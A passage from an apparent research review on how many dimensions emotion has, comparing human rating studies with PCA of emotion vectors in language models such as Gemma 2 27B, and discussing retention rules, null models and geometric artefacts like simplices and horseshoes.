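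The methods measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that the data have no unambiguous structure, a conclusion Azari and colleagues suggest one might draw. A topic model finds groups of words that occur together, parallel analysis finds components larger than those of random data, and split-half analysis finds patterns that recur in a second group of people. If the 34 words represented 34 independent and reliable feelings, the three methods would correctly give different results. A topic model would find no smaller set, parallel analysis would keep almost no components, and split-half analysis would find 34 dimensions.

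The researchers also compared the ticked words with the 14 rating scales. They labelled each video with its most frequently ticked emotion and kept the nine emotions that came first for at least 2.9% of the videos, including awe, disgust, fear and romance. A neural network trained on the ratings identified the correct emotion 47% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. The ratings therefore contain a lot of information about which emotion a viewer felt, but far from enough to identify it. When the researchers grouped the videos by their ratings without using the labels, the best solution had three clusters. One contained videos of adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. The clusters are groups of videos in a space of 14 scales, so finding three of them doesn't support three as the number of dimensions.

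One of Azari and colleagues' criticisms of the original study is mistaken. Cowen and Keltner reported that viewers agreed significantly on at least one emotion for 75% of the videos. Azari and colleagues give a much lower figure of 41.6%, but this is the share of videos whose top emotion was one of the nine common ones. A video for which every viewer ticked "relief" would not have counted, because relief was not among the nine.

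### Three dimensions from different questions

Han and Adolphs surveyed more than 1,000 people about their emotional responses to roughly 150 short stories and 1,000 videos, and to more than 10,000 experiences in their daily lives during 2020. They narrowed an initial set of about 70 terms to 28 rating scales. Some named emotions, such as fear and happiness, and others measured general qualities, such as valence and self-relevance. A third set, inspired by biology, included how persistent an emotion is and how widely it generalises across situations. Five scales were unreliable, leaving 23 for the stories and videos. The comparable set for daily life had 18.

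The researchers used six common rules for choosing the number of factors, including parallel analysis and Velicer's minimum average partial procedure. The rules gave different numbers, so the researchers prioritized cross-validation. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on half of the data and tested how well the resulting model fitted the other half. They also repeated the analysis with random subsets of the scales and of the stories, videos or experiences to see which factors were stable.

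| | Stories | Videos | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors suggested by the six rules | 2 or 3 | 1, 4 or 6 | 1, 2, 6 or 8 |
| Factors supported by cross-validation | 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Factors kept | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of common variance | 82% | 81% | 54% |
| Share with one more factor | 84% | 83% | 58% |

For videos and daily life, the researchers kept a number of factors that none of the six rules had suggested. For videos, they chose three factors over four because the four-factor solution had a "safety" factor that was unstable when they removed scales. For daily life, they chose four because a "negative affect" factor was unstable in the three-factor solution. For stories, cross-validation favoured two factors, but three were also stable, and they kept the third "for completeness".

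The researchers explain these decisions openly, and the decisions are reasonable, but others would have been too. The fourth factor in daily life accounts for 5% of the common variance, and a fifth would have added only slightly less. The evidence for a small number of large factors is stronger than the evidence for exactly three or four.

The first two factors in the stories and videos were valence and arousal. The third, "generalizability", was new. It depended mainly on how widely an emotion generalises across situations and behaviours, and on how common and surprising it is. Cowen and Keltner could not have found this factor from the words people ticked, because their list contained only emotions, not general properties like these. Han and Adolphs left out the main scales for this factor when they studied emotions in daily life, and found a factor for how common and persistent an emotion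 is instead. Their results show that a dimension can appear or disappear depending on which questions are asked.

They also found no clear clusters, even for basic emotions such as anger and fear. When they had an algorithm divide the videos into 30 groups, the groups barely matched the 30 emotions the videos were meant to evoke, with an agreement of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the stories, with 20 emotions, the agreement was 0.24. Part of the mismatch may come from the rating scales, since a video that evokes nostalgia is hard to separate from other pleasant videos if raters aren't asked about nostalgia. Although the two teams disagree about the number of dimensions, they agree that feelings vary gradually.

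The most informative result is one that Han and Adolphs included as a check. They applied a method from Cowen's group, principal preserved component analysis, which also compares two sets of ratings of the same material. Unlike canonical correlation analysis, it uses the same weights for both sets and maximises their covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(X\alpha, Y\alpha)$$

If the two sets were identical, this would be ordinary PCA. With two independent sets, random errors tend to cancel, and the components reflect what the sets have in common. Counting every statistically significant component, the researchers found 14 dimensions for the stories and 16 for the videos. The first three components nearly matched the factors they had already found, with correlations of at least 0.89 in absolute value. The remaining components, about a dozen, were smaller but also recurred.

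### Twenty-one dimensions in two languages

Do these smaller dimensions reflect more than English vocabulary? Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, showed the same 2,185 videos to 1,332 people who answered in English and 61 who answered in Japanese. Most of the first group lived in North America or Europe. Both groups chose from the original 34 emotions, translated for the Japanese group, and rated the intensity of each one they chose from 1 to 100.

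The researchers used principal preserved component analysis to find patterns shared by the two languages. They again tested each pattern on participants left out of the analysis, and found 21 significant dimensions. Agreement between the languages was also higher for many specific emotions, such as interest, than for valence and arousal. This is evidence against the view that valence and arousal are universal while finer distinctions depend on language.

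The Japanese sample was small, and each person rated 274 videos on average, so a few people's habits could have influenced the results. The test reduces this risk by requiring a pattern to hold across participants. A small sample also makes weak dimensions harder to detect, so the drop from 27 to 21 doesn't show that six dimensions are absent among Japanese speakers. The study gives good evidence that many of the smaller dimensions aren't unique to English speakers. But because both groups saw the same videos and chose from the same list, the study can't show which dimensions would appear if Japanese researchers had started with emotion words from their own language.

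### Reliable dimensions and large dimensions

Lin and colleagues, who include Han and Adolphs, attribute much of the gap between 27 and three to different criteria for keeping a dimension. Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that was statistically reliable, while Han and Adolphs relied mainly on cross-validation and the share of variance explained. The reanalyses let us compare the two kinds of criterion on the same ratings.

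| Ratings | Count based on size | Count based on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 34 ticked words, videos | 5 | 24 to 27 |
| 23 scales, videos | 3 | 16 |
| 23 scales, stories | 3 | 14 |

The counts in the middle column follow somewhat different rules, with parallel analysis used for the ticked words and cross-validation, stability and variance used for the scales. Even so, the count of reliable dimensions is about five times the count of large ones in every row. For the videos, both counts are roughly two-thirds higher with 34 words than with 23 scales, though the answer format and the participants also differed. The number of questions also limits the count, so no analysis of 23 scales could have found 27 dimensions.

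A dimension can pass a test of reliability and still account for little of the variance. Suppose people's true reactions of fear and horror each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.95 across the videos. Their sum accounts for 97.5% of the reliable variance and their difference for 2.5%. If each group's answers contain errors with a variance of 0.25, the sum correlates at 0.89 between the two groups and the difference at only 0.17. But across 2,185 videos, a correlation of 0.17 is almost eight standard errors above zero. A test of reliability would therefore keep both dimensions, while a researcher who looks at the share of variance would probably keep only the sum.

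With 100 videos, the same correlation would be less than two standard errors above zero and might not be significant. The count depends on the amount of data, as the number of factors does. This is another reason to treat 27 as a minimum for this kind of task and not as the number of human emotions.

Lin and colleagues consider both criteria defensible. They suggest that the large dimensions account for most of the variation in people's experience, while the reliable ones describe distinctions between people's concepts of emotion. The first claim is fair, but the second doesn't follow from the statistics. Both studies asked people how they felt, and the 16 dimensions in Han and Adolphs's video ratings come from the same answers as the three large ones. A small dimension could reflect a difference in feeling or in wording, and we can't tell which from its share of the variance.

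This share also depends on how researchers design the study. If 2% of the videos evoke nostalgia and 30% evoke amusement, and viewers always agree, the answers for amusement have about 11 times the variance of those for nostalgia, even if nostalgia feels just as distinctive. Researchers can remove this effect by giving every scale the same variance, but then the result depends on how many scales they devote to each emotion. With 23 scales, a feeling that only one scale measures accounts for about 4% of the variance, however vivid it is.

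## What changes when the retention rules are applied to activations?

Psychologists devised their retention rules for tables with many rows, one for each person, and few columns, one for each question. Emotion vectors form a table with far more columns than rows. In Hollowell's study of Gemma 2 27B, the table has 171 rows, one for each emotion, and 4,608 columns, one for each coordinate. Each row is also an average over 1,200 stories, whereas a row in a questionnaire study usually holds one person's answers on one occasion. The shape of the table makes some of the rules useless, and the averaging removes so much noise that a test for noise may keep almost every component.

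### More columns than rows

The problem with the table's shape is clearest with Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above one. If every entry in the table is independent random noise with a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to about 4,608. Only 170 of them are above zero, so those 170 average about 27. Random matrix theory predicts that nearly all of them fall between 17.7 and 38.5, so Kaiser's rule would keep all 170 components even though the table contains only noise.

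A researcher could swap the table's rows and columns, treating the 171 emotions as questions and the 4,608 coordinates as respondents. But 4,608 would be a misleadingly large sample size, because the network computes all the coordinates together from the same stories, whereas people usually answer a questionnaire independently. A wider model would add coordinates without adding stories or emotions.

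Horn's comparison with random data still works if the random table has the same shape as the real one. With independent coordinates of equal variance, the largest component would hold about

$$\frac{1}{170}\left(1 + \sqrt{170/4608}\right)^2 = 0.84\%$$

of the variance. The fraction 1/170 is what each component would hold if all were equal, and the bracket allows for chance. Hollowell's first three components hold 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6%, so even the third is nearly 14 times as large as this threshold. All three are clearly more than independent noise. The open question is how many of the other 167 are as well.

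### What three shares can settle

The first three components hold 51.7% of the variance, leaving 48.3% for the other 167. None of these can hold more than the third component's 11.6%. If the remaining variance is as concentrated as possible, four of the later components hold 11.6% each and a fifth holds 1.9%, so eight components hold all the variance. If it is spread evenly, each of the 167 holds 0.29%.

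These two cases give the limits of the participation ratio, as they did for Claude's vectors. In terms of the shares $p_j$, the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + p_3^2 + \dots}$$

The squares of the first three shares add up to 0.103. If the remainder is concentrated, it adds 0.054 to that sum, which gives a ratio of 6.4. If it is spread evenly, it adds only 0.001, which gives a ratio of 9.6. Any other distribution gives a ratio between these two. The same reasoning puts much looser bounds on the other counts.

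| Count for Gemma's emotion vectors | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Components above zero | 8 | 170 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 5 | 67 |
| Components above the 0.84% threshold | 3 | 60 |
| Participation ratio | 6.4 | 9.6 |

The participation ratio has a narrow range because it squares each component's share of the variance, which makes small shares almost vanish. It therefore gives little information about how many components there are. Eight components would give a ratio of 6.4, and 170 would give 9.6. It also doesn't count causes, since eight equal influences have a ratio of 8, while one component with 35% of the variance and a hundred small equal ones have a ratio of 7.9.

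Researchers who study other concepts often use a variance threshold, which is more sensitive to the small components. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines vectors for 377 to 463 roles that a language model can play, and reports that 4 to 19 components account for 70% of the variance, depending on the model. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a threshold of 98% and finds 60 to 70 dimensions. It says that this number depends on the threshold and the estimation method, and claims only that it stays in this range when the amount of data changes.

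### Noise from stories and uncertainty about words

The 0.84% threshold comes from a random table with as much variance as the real one. This threshold is far too high for testing whether a component reflects accidents of particular stories, because such accidents account for little of the variance in averages over 1,200 stories. In Scherbakov and colleagues' study, vectors from separate halves of the data had a similarity of 0.99, which implies that about 1% of the variance in each vector was noise.

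If noise makes up roughly 1% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors and is independent across coordinates, the largest noise component would hold 1% of 0.84%, or about 0.008%, of the total variance. The emotion vectors' components after the third hold 0.29% on average, about 35 times as much. Unless their shares shrink very quickly, most of the 170 components would pass a test for this kind of noise.

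In a smaller study, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for the same 171 emotions from only nine stories each. More than half of the variance in Scherbakov and colleagues' eight-story vectors was noise. If the nine-story vectors are similarly noisy, sampling noise could dominate many of the smaller components, so testing for it would be well worthwhile.

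More stories can't settle which concepts belong in the analysis. Suppose the 171 words were a random sample from a large, normally distributed population of emotion words. The standard error of an eigenvalue would then be roughly

$$\lambda\sqrt{2/171}$$

or 11% of its size. The second and third components differ by 1.8 percentage points, and the standard error of this difference is about 1.9 points. Another list of words could therefore easily swap or blend these two components, even if every vector were free of noise.

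This is only a rough guide, because researchers choose emotion words deliberately and often include near-synonyms. In Gemma, the vector for "afraid" has a cosine similarity of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened", so PCA counts nearly the same point three times. With enough stories, a significance test would also detect any consistent difference between how Claude writes about "afraid" and "scared" characters, adding a dimension that few people would regard as a separate emotion.

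The choice of topics also adds uncertainty, because the 1,200 stories for each emotion cover only 100 topics. Some components may reflect how particular emotions play out in the situations chosen, such as a dispute with a neighbour over a fence. More stories on the same topics would only make such components look more reliable.

### What each null model rules out

A component can stand out from one kind of artificial data but not from another, so it matters which kind researchers choose.

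| Comparison | What it preserves | What a surviving component may still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | The size of the table and its total variance | A few coordinates with very large values |
| Values shuffled within each coordinate | The values in each coordinate | Correlated noise from the stories |
| Emotion labels shuffled among stories | The activations for each story | Writing habits that go with an emotion word |
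| Vectors from separate halves of the data | The emotion labels | Anything the two halves share |

Suppose all the coordinates are independent, but one has 100 times the variance of the others. This coordinate alone would produce a component with nearly 3% of the variance, far above the threshold of 0.84%. Shuffling the 171 values within each coordinate doesn't change its variance, so the shuffled tables produce an equally large component and the real one no longer stands out.

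One weakness of shuffling within coordinates is that large components raise the threshold for smaller ones, an effect that *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls shadowing. The newer retention rules reduce this problem by allowing for the components already found. For Gemma's fourth component, this adjustment lowers the random-matrix threshold from 0.84% to 0.41%.

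The other weakness is that coordinates in a network are correlated even when emotion plays no part. If we divided the stories into 171 groups at random, the group averages would differ only by sampling error. But that error would be correlated across coordinates, so some components would probably still stand out from shuffled data.

Shuffling the emotion labels among the stories avoids this problem, because averages computed with shuffled labels contain the same kind of correlated noise as the real ones. The researcher recomputes all 171 averages with the shuffled labels, runs PCA on them, and repeats this many times. Hollowell's set has exactly 12 stories for each emotion on each topic, so it would be best to shuffle the labels within each topic. Shuffling across topics would give some emotions more stories about fences than others, which would add noise that the real vectors don't have.

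No study seems to have used Horn's method, label shuffling or cross-validated PCA to count the components of averaged emotion vectors. Choi and Weber came close, but compared eigenvalues from a map of distances between emotions. The closest use of label shuffling is in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, where Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters as they solved arithmetic problems such as 23 × 17. They read the activations at the equals sign. For each of 108 concepts, such as the last digit of the answer, they averaged the activations for each value and subtracted the overall mean. They then shuffled the values among the problems 1,000 times and kept the components that exceeded the 99th percentile of the shuffled results.

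At least one component passed in 89% of the combinations of model, layer and concept. Those combinations had a median of nine passing components, a mean of 18.3 and a maximum of 199. Ten averages span at most nine dimensions, so a count of nine for a digit would mean the test had kept every available component. The results fit the expectation that a test for sampling noise keeps many components when each average covers a lot of data.

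These components may not belong to the concept used to find them. Between 78% and 91% of pairs of concepts had subspaces that aligned more closely than expected by chance. In 23 × 17, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the last digit of the answer. Shuffling the last digits can show that activations differ with the digit, but not that the model represents the digit separately from the product 21.

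Kumar and colleagues also compared the rest of the activations with independent noise. For addition, the largest remaining eigenvalue was on average six to eight times what they expected from noise, so variation outside a concept's components is far from independent across coordinates. If the noise in Gemma's emotion vectors were eight times as concentrated as independent noise, the threshold would rise from 0.008% to about 0.07%, which is still only a quarter of the average share of the later components.

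None of these comparisons can identify a confound that varies consistently with the concept. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports an example from the differences between pairs of word vectors in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 0, the first component of these differences mainly reflected the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. A component like this would stand out from every kind of shuffled data, and would also recur in separate halves of the data if both contained the same words.

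### Cross-validated PCA

Cross-validated PCA uses two independent sets of measurements to estimate how much variance each component would have without sampling noise. Stringer and colleagues proposed it for recordings of neurons during two presentations of the same images, as *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) explains. For emotion vectors, two sets of stories can take the place of the two presentations:

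1. Divide the 100 topics into two sets of 50. For each emotion, average the activations over the 600 stories in each set. This gives two tables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with one row per emotion.
2. Centre both tables by subtracting the average row.
3. Run PCA on $X_1$ to find the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$
4. Project both tables onto each direction and compute the covariance between the two sets of projections:

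$$c_j = \frac{1}{171}(X_1 v_j)^{T}(X_2 v_j)$$

5. Swap the two tables, repeat the procedure with other divisions of the topics, and average the results.

An ordinary eigenvalue of $X_1$ is an average of squares, so errors in $X_1$ inflate the largest eigenvalues. The independent errors in the two tables tend to cancel in $c_j$, as they did with two groups of viewers. With pure noise, the values of $c_j$ scatter around zero and are often negative, which an average of squares can't be.

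Cross-validated PCA resembles the principal preserved component analysis that Han and Adolphs borrowed from Cowen's group, but it chooses the directions from one table instead of both and tests them on the other. The researcher can then count the values of $c_j$ that are reliably above zero, or compute a participation ratio from them.

If noise makes up only about 1% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors, removing it would barely change the participation ratio. Splitting the stories by topic could matter more, because it would also remove variance that depends on particular plots. Researchers could measure this effect by repeating the analysis with halves that contain different stories on the same topics and comparing the results.

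Hollowell has released the averaged vectors, so anyone can compute all 170 shares from them. But the vectors for individual stories can't be recovered from the averages. The release includes instructions for generating the stories but not the stories themselves, so a researcher who needs those vectors would have to generate a new set of stories and run it through Gemma. The computing time is modest, since Hollowell's whole project took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, not counting story generation.

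A simpler check is to run PCA on each half separately and compare the components, but components of similar size can swap places or blend. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* (2024) applies this check to two large collections of data on people's characteristics, using a matching algorithm to handle changes in order. The first five components agreed moderately well between halves in at least 95% of the splits. Most later ones agreed poorly, but a few very small components were also reliable, including the 69th to 73rd in one collection. Parallel analysis would miss these because it stops at the first component that fails.

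The two sets of measurements also need to be independent. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subspace shared by the middle and late layers of models such as Llama 3.1 70B. They had the models name everyday objects from descriptions and used a permutation test to choose the number of shared dimensions. Such a test can show that several layers arrange the objects in the same way, but it can't rule out that the arrangement is an accident of the particular descriptions, because the same text passes through every layer.

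### Bi-cross-validation

A different method tests whether patterns found in some emotions predict the vectors of others. *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) is named after it. The method hides some rows and some columns at the same time:

1. Choose some emotions and some coordinates, and hide the block $A$ where they meet. Let $B$ hold the other coordinates of these emotions, $C$ the chosen coordinates of the other emotions, and $D$ everything else.
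2. Reduce $D$ to its first $k$ components and call the result $D_k$.
3. Predict the hidden block as $\hat{A} = B D_k^{+} C$, where $D_k^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of division for matrices.
4. Measure the squared error, repeat with other blocks, and keep the $k$ with the smallest average error.

When each block holds a single number, step 3 is a simple proportion. If $D = 2$, $B = 4$ and $C = 3$, the hidden number should be $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$. The prediction misses real patterns if it uses too few components, and it also includes noise from $D$ if it uses too many.

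*Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) applies this method and related ones to the activity of 49 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex during 27 movement tasks. Researchers had guessed that such activity has anywhere from seven to 20 or more dimensions.

On emotion vectors, the method may count correlated noise as a real pattern, a problem cross-validated PCA doesn't have. If an unusual story shifts many coordinates together, the visible coordinates can help predict the hidden ones even though the shift is noise.

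The two methods would also give different results for distinct emotions. Suppose a model represents 27 emotions as the corners of a simplex. With little noise, cross-validated PCA would find all 26 dimensions. Bi-cross-validation would find few or none, because knowing the positions of 26 emotions barely helps predict the direction of the 27th. Like factor analysis, it counts patterns that several emotions share, so it would miss an emotion like "awe" in the earlier example if it shared none with the others.

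### Centring and scaling

Some decisions made before PCA also change the count, most drastically the decision to skip centring. Without centring, the first component mostly points from zero to the average activation. If the squared length of this average is nine times the variance among the emotions, the first component holds about 90% of the total squared length, and the participation ratio falls to about 1.2 even though the emotions' activations are unchanged.

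The choice of average matters less. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each of eight emotions with the mean of the other seven, not with the mean of all eight. If $m_e$ is the average for one emotion and $\bar{m}$ the mean of all eight, the resulting vector is

$$m_e - \frac{8\bar{m} - m_e}{7} = \frac{8}{7}(m_e - \bar{m})$$

Every vector is 8/7 times as long as it would otherwise be, and the shares of variance stay the same.

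Scaling the coordinates before PCA can make a large difference. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) scale each coordinate to a variance of 1. If one coordinate held 20% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors, this step would reduce its share to 1/4608, or 0.02%. Scaling would also amplify coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise.

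Extreme coordinates may be important. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) tested the effect of disabling coordinates one at a time. Disabling most of them had little effect on a model's answers to abstract algebra questions, but disabling any of a few sharply reduced its accuracy. If scaling the coordinates changes the count greatly, a few coordinates probably account for much of the structure, and researchers should report the counts with and without scaling.

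Vector length also affects the result, because a vector twice as long contributes four times as much variance. In Gemma, length correlates at 0.41 with an emotion's position on the valence component. "Playful" and "kind" have some of the longest vectors, and "troubled" and "upset" some of the shortest. Giving every vector the same length would reduce the influence of the longest ones on the components.

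### Removing neutral-text components

Like Sofroniew and colleagues, Hollowell removed the main components of emotionally neutral text, which reduced the variance among Gemma's emotion vectors by 18%. The first component's correlation with human valence ratings rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and the second component's correlation with arousal ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.67. This step therefore seems to change the two axes little, but it may change their shares of the variance.

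After the removal, the first component holds 26.7% of the remaining 82% of the variance, or about 22% of the original total. Its original share was between 22%, if none of the removed variance belonged to it, and 40%, if all of it did. The participation ratio before the removal could therefore have been well outside the range of 6.4 to 9.6.

PCA gives the same result whether researchers centre the vectors before or after removing the neutral components, because it centres them anyway. Van der Ben and colleagues removed the components before centring their averages. The choice of neutral text can matter, because it determines which directions researchers remove. Hollowell used 500 dialogues with an AI assistant, van der Ben and colleagues used 40 stories, and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses 12,810 Reddit comments. All three studies remove enough components to account for half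 the variance in their neutral texts, but these components may reflect the format of a dialogue in one study and the subject of a Reddit comment in another.

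## Which geometric patterns appear in data that lack the claimed structure?

Comparing components with random or shuffled data shows whether they are larger than expected by chance. But researchers also draw conclusions from shapes, such as a triangle of categories or a circle of emotions, and these need the same kind of check. Several shapes that seem to reveal structure also appear in random groups of words, random walks and filled discs.

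### Simplices and right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry for categories such as "animal" and "mammal". They studied unembedding vectors. A language model has one for each token in its vocabulary, and the better that vector matches the model's final activations, the more likely the model is to choose that token next. They computed a vector for "animal" from the unembedding vectors of words for animals, and did the same for other categories.

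They made two main claims. The first is that the step from a category to one of its subcategories is perpendicular to the category's own vector. If $\ell$ stands for a category's vector, then

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The second claim is that sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, lie at the corners of a simplex, and that more complex concepts form polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes with any number of corners. The 2024 workshop version reports tests in Google's Gemma model on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

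Before measuring any angles, the researchers whitened the unembedding vectors. If $\gamma$ is a token's vector, $\bar\gamma$ the average over the vocabulary and $C$ the covariance matrix, the whitened vector is

$$g = C^{-1/2}(\gamma - \bar\gamma)$$

This stretches and squeezes the space until the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction.

In a 2025 post for the ICLR conference's blog track, Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on five made-up categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and simplices as for animals. They then replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model, and the real animal categories still produced both patterns. In a third test, words for joy appeared perpendicular to those for sadness, although the researchers expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

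A toy example shows where the right angles can come from. Suppose a model has six tokens and six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular and equally long, apart from a shift that doesn't affect the result. Put any three of them, $a$, $b$ and $c$, into a made-up category called "blegg", and let $a$ alone form the subcategory "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens and each token has length 1, then

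$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{lant}} = \frac{a+b+c}{3} \cdot a = \frac{1}{3} \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{blegg}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so the right angle is exact even though the categories are meaningless. The same is true for any subcategory whose tokens all belong to the larger category.

Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors perpendicular to each other. But in $n$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022, which puts the two directions about one degree from perpendicular.

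Simplices are even easier to produce. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. A larger set of categories forms a polytope with every category at a corner unless some category is a weighted average of the others, meaning that it lies inside their convex hull. In 2,048 dimensions, a random point almost never does. A hundred points span only 99 dimensions, so another random point is almost certain to lie outside the flat space they span. Even when the points outnumber the dimensions, a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi implies that it would take roughly $10^{305}$ random points before one was likely to fall inside the hull of the rest.

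### What survives of the hierarchy

Park and colleagues replied that the plot of joy and sadness was misleading, because the critics had never computed a vector for joy. When they computed one from the critics' word lists, its cosine similarity with the sadness vector was 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees. They also argued that the two vectors needn't point in opposite directions, since some contexts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely.

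They agreed that their original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added several. One baseline replaced each parent category with a random one. The right angles disappeared, which shows that high dimensionality alone doesn't produce them. If two unrelated vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the vector from the first to the second makes an angle of 135 degrees with the first, not 90.

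Another baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens but kept each category's list of words. A subcategory might then contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent would contain those three plus the vectors for "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles still appeared, as the toy example predicts.

The most informative test computed parent and child vectors from separate sets of words. In the toy example, removing the overlap changes the cosine from zero to

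$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + p/c}}$$

where $p$ and $c$ are the numbers of tokens used for the parent and the child. With three times as many tokens for the parent, the cosine is −0.5 and the angle is 120 degrees. Park and colleagues found that the right angles did disappear for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is what one would expect if words for animals share a component that means "animal", and words for mammals add a perpendicular component of their own. Subtracting the parent then leaves only the added part.

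Park and colleagues also extended the comparison to the full WordNet hierarchy. They compared the similarities between vectors with the number of steps between the same concepts in WordNet, using shuffled vectors as a baseline. Nonsense categories can't pass this test because they have no place in the hierarchy.

Right angles between levels of a hierarchy therefore still count as evidence, provided that the two levels are computed from different words. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this geometry to which words occur together in text. On that account, the geometry is a real pattern that models learn from language, not a side effect of high-dimensional space.

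By contrast, a simplex of 27 emotion vectors is no evidence for 27 distinct emotions, because 27 random lists of words would form one too. The simplex's size may be more informative than its shape. The average of 100 unrelated, perpendicular vectors is only a tenth as long as each of them, whereas the vectors of related words have a longer average. In a small replication, the corners for tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary did lie closer to the centre than those for animals.

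### Curves from a single gradient

PCA can also add dimensions to data that have only one. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied this with votes in the US House of Representatives. They took 401 members and 669 votes from 2005 and measured the distance between two members as the share of votes on which they disagreed. Because they trusted this measure most for members who vote alike, they converted each distance $d$ into

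$$1 - e^{-d}$$

which is almost equal to $d$ when $d$ is small but levels off as it grows. They then mapped the members with multidimensional scaling and saw two curves shaped like horseshoes, one for each party.

To explain the shape, they worked out what happens when people differ in just one way. Imagine members spaced evenly along a line from left to right, at positions $x$ between 0 and 1. If the researchers knew all the distances exactly, the method would return a straight line. With distances that level off, the first two components are approximately

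$$\sin\big(3.67(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(6.39(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

The sine rises along nearly the whole line, so the first component orders the members. The cosine is high in the middle and low at both ends. The two components form a horseshoe when plotted against each other.

The second component has this shape because it must be uncorrelated with the first, yet still take similar values for neighbours on the line, since they are similar. The simplest smooth pattern that meets both conditions has similar values at the two ends and contrasting values in the middle. It can appear as a U or an arch because the sign of a component is arbitrary. Later components meet the same conditions by going up and down more often.

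These extra components are substantial. In this model, the eigenvalues sum to 0.132 and the first two are about 0.069 and 0.024, so the first component holds 52% of the variance and the second 18%. The participation ratio is about 3.2, even though one number is enough to locate each member. More data would not remove the second component, and it would also appear in separate halves of the votes.

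The actual votes gave three components. The first separated the parties, and the other two, which were much smaller and about equal in size, arranged the members within each party. Diaconis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which each member has only a party and a position along a line. Someone who interpreted the three components literally might have looked for three separate political issues.

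But a horseshoe doesn't prove there is only one gradient. Two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, each took the liberal side on three of 20 votes that a campaign group had selected, but never on the same vote. They therefore have the same liberal score from the group, but they are far apart on the map.

Neuroscientists have run into a related problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA produces "phantom oscillations", components that look like waves, when signals are smooth in time or space or are shifted copies of one another. A researcher who sees these components might conclude that the brain area oscillates, even though the recordings only change slowly.

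A random walk is an extreme case, because its only structure is that each position is close to the one before. The point moves through a space of very many dimensions and takes each step in a fresh random direction. For a long walk, the principal components are cosine waves in time, and component $j$ holds $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the variance. A plot of the first two, which hold 61% and 15%, shows a smooth arc and contains about three-quarters of the variance.

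The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar twisted form, because neighbouring counts have similar activations. PCA alone could not have shown that this curve was more than an artefact, but researchers showed it by overwriting the activations. Dyer and Kording illustrate this limit of PCA with three datasets that have the same principal components: a single cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

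### Could valence pass for arousal?

A horseshoe could mislead researchers who study emotion. Suppose a model's emotion vectors differed only in valence, and the distances between them levelled off for very different emotions. The first component would run from unpleasant to pleasant, and the second would contrast strong feelings of either kind with mild ones. People tend to rate strong feelings as somewhat more arousing, so the second component would correlate with arousal ratings, and researchers might well call it arousal.

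This explains little of what researchers have found in Gemma 2 27B. The second component there correlates only 0.24 with the strength of valence, meaning how far an emotion is from neutral in either direction. If the component were related to arousal only through the strength of valence, its correlation with arousal could not exceed 0.24, but Hollowell reports a correlation of 0.67.

The order of the emotions along Claude's second component also suggests that the component reflects more than valence. A horseshoe made from valence alone would put emotions of equal valence in the same place, but "serene" and "playful" are both pleasant and lie towards opposite ends.

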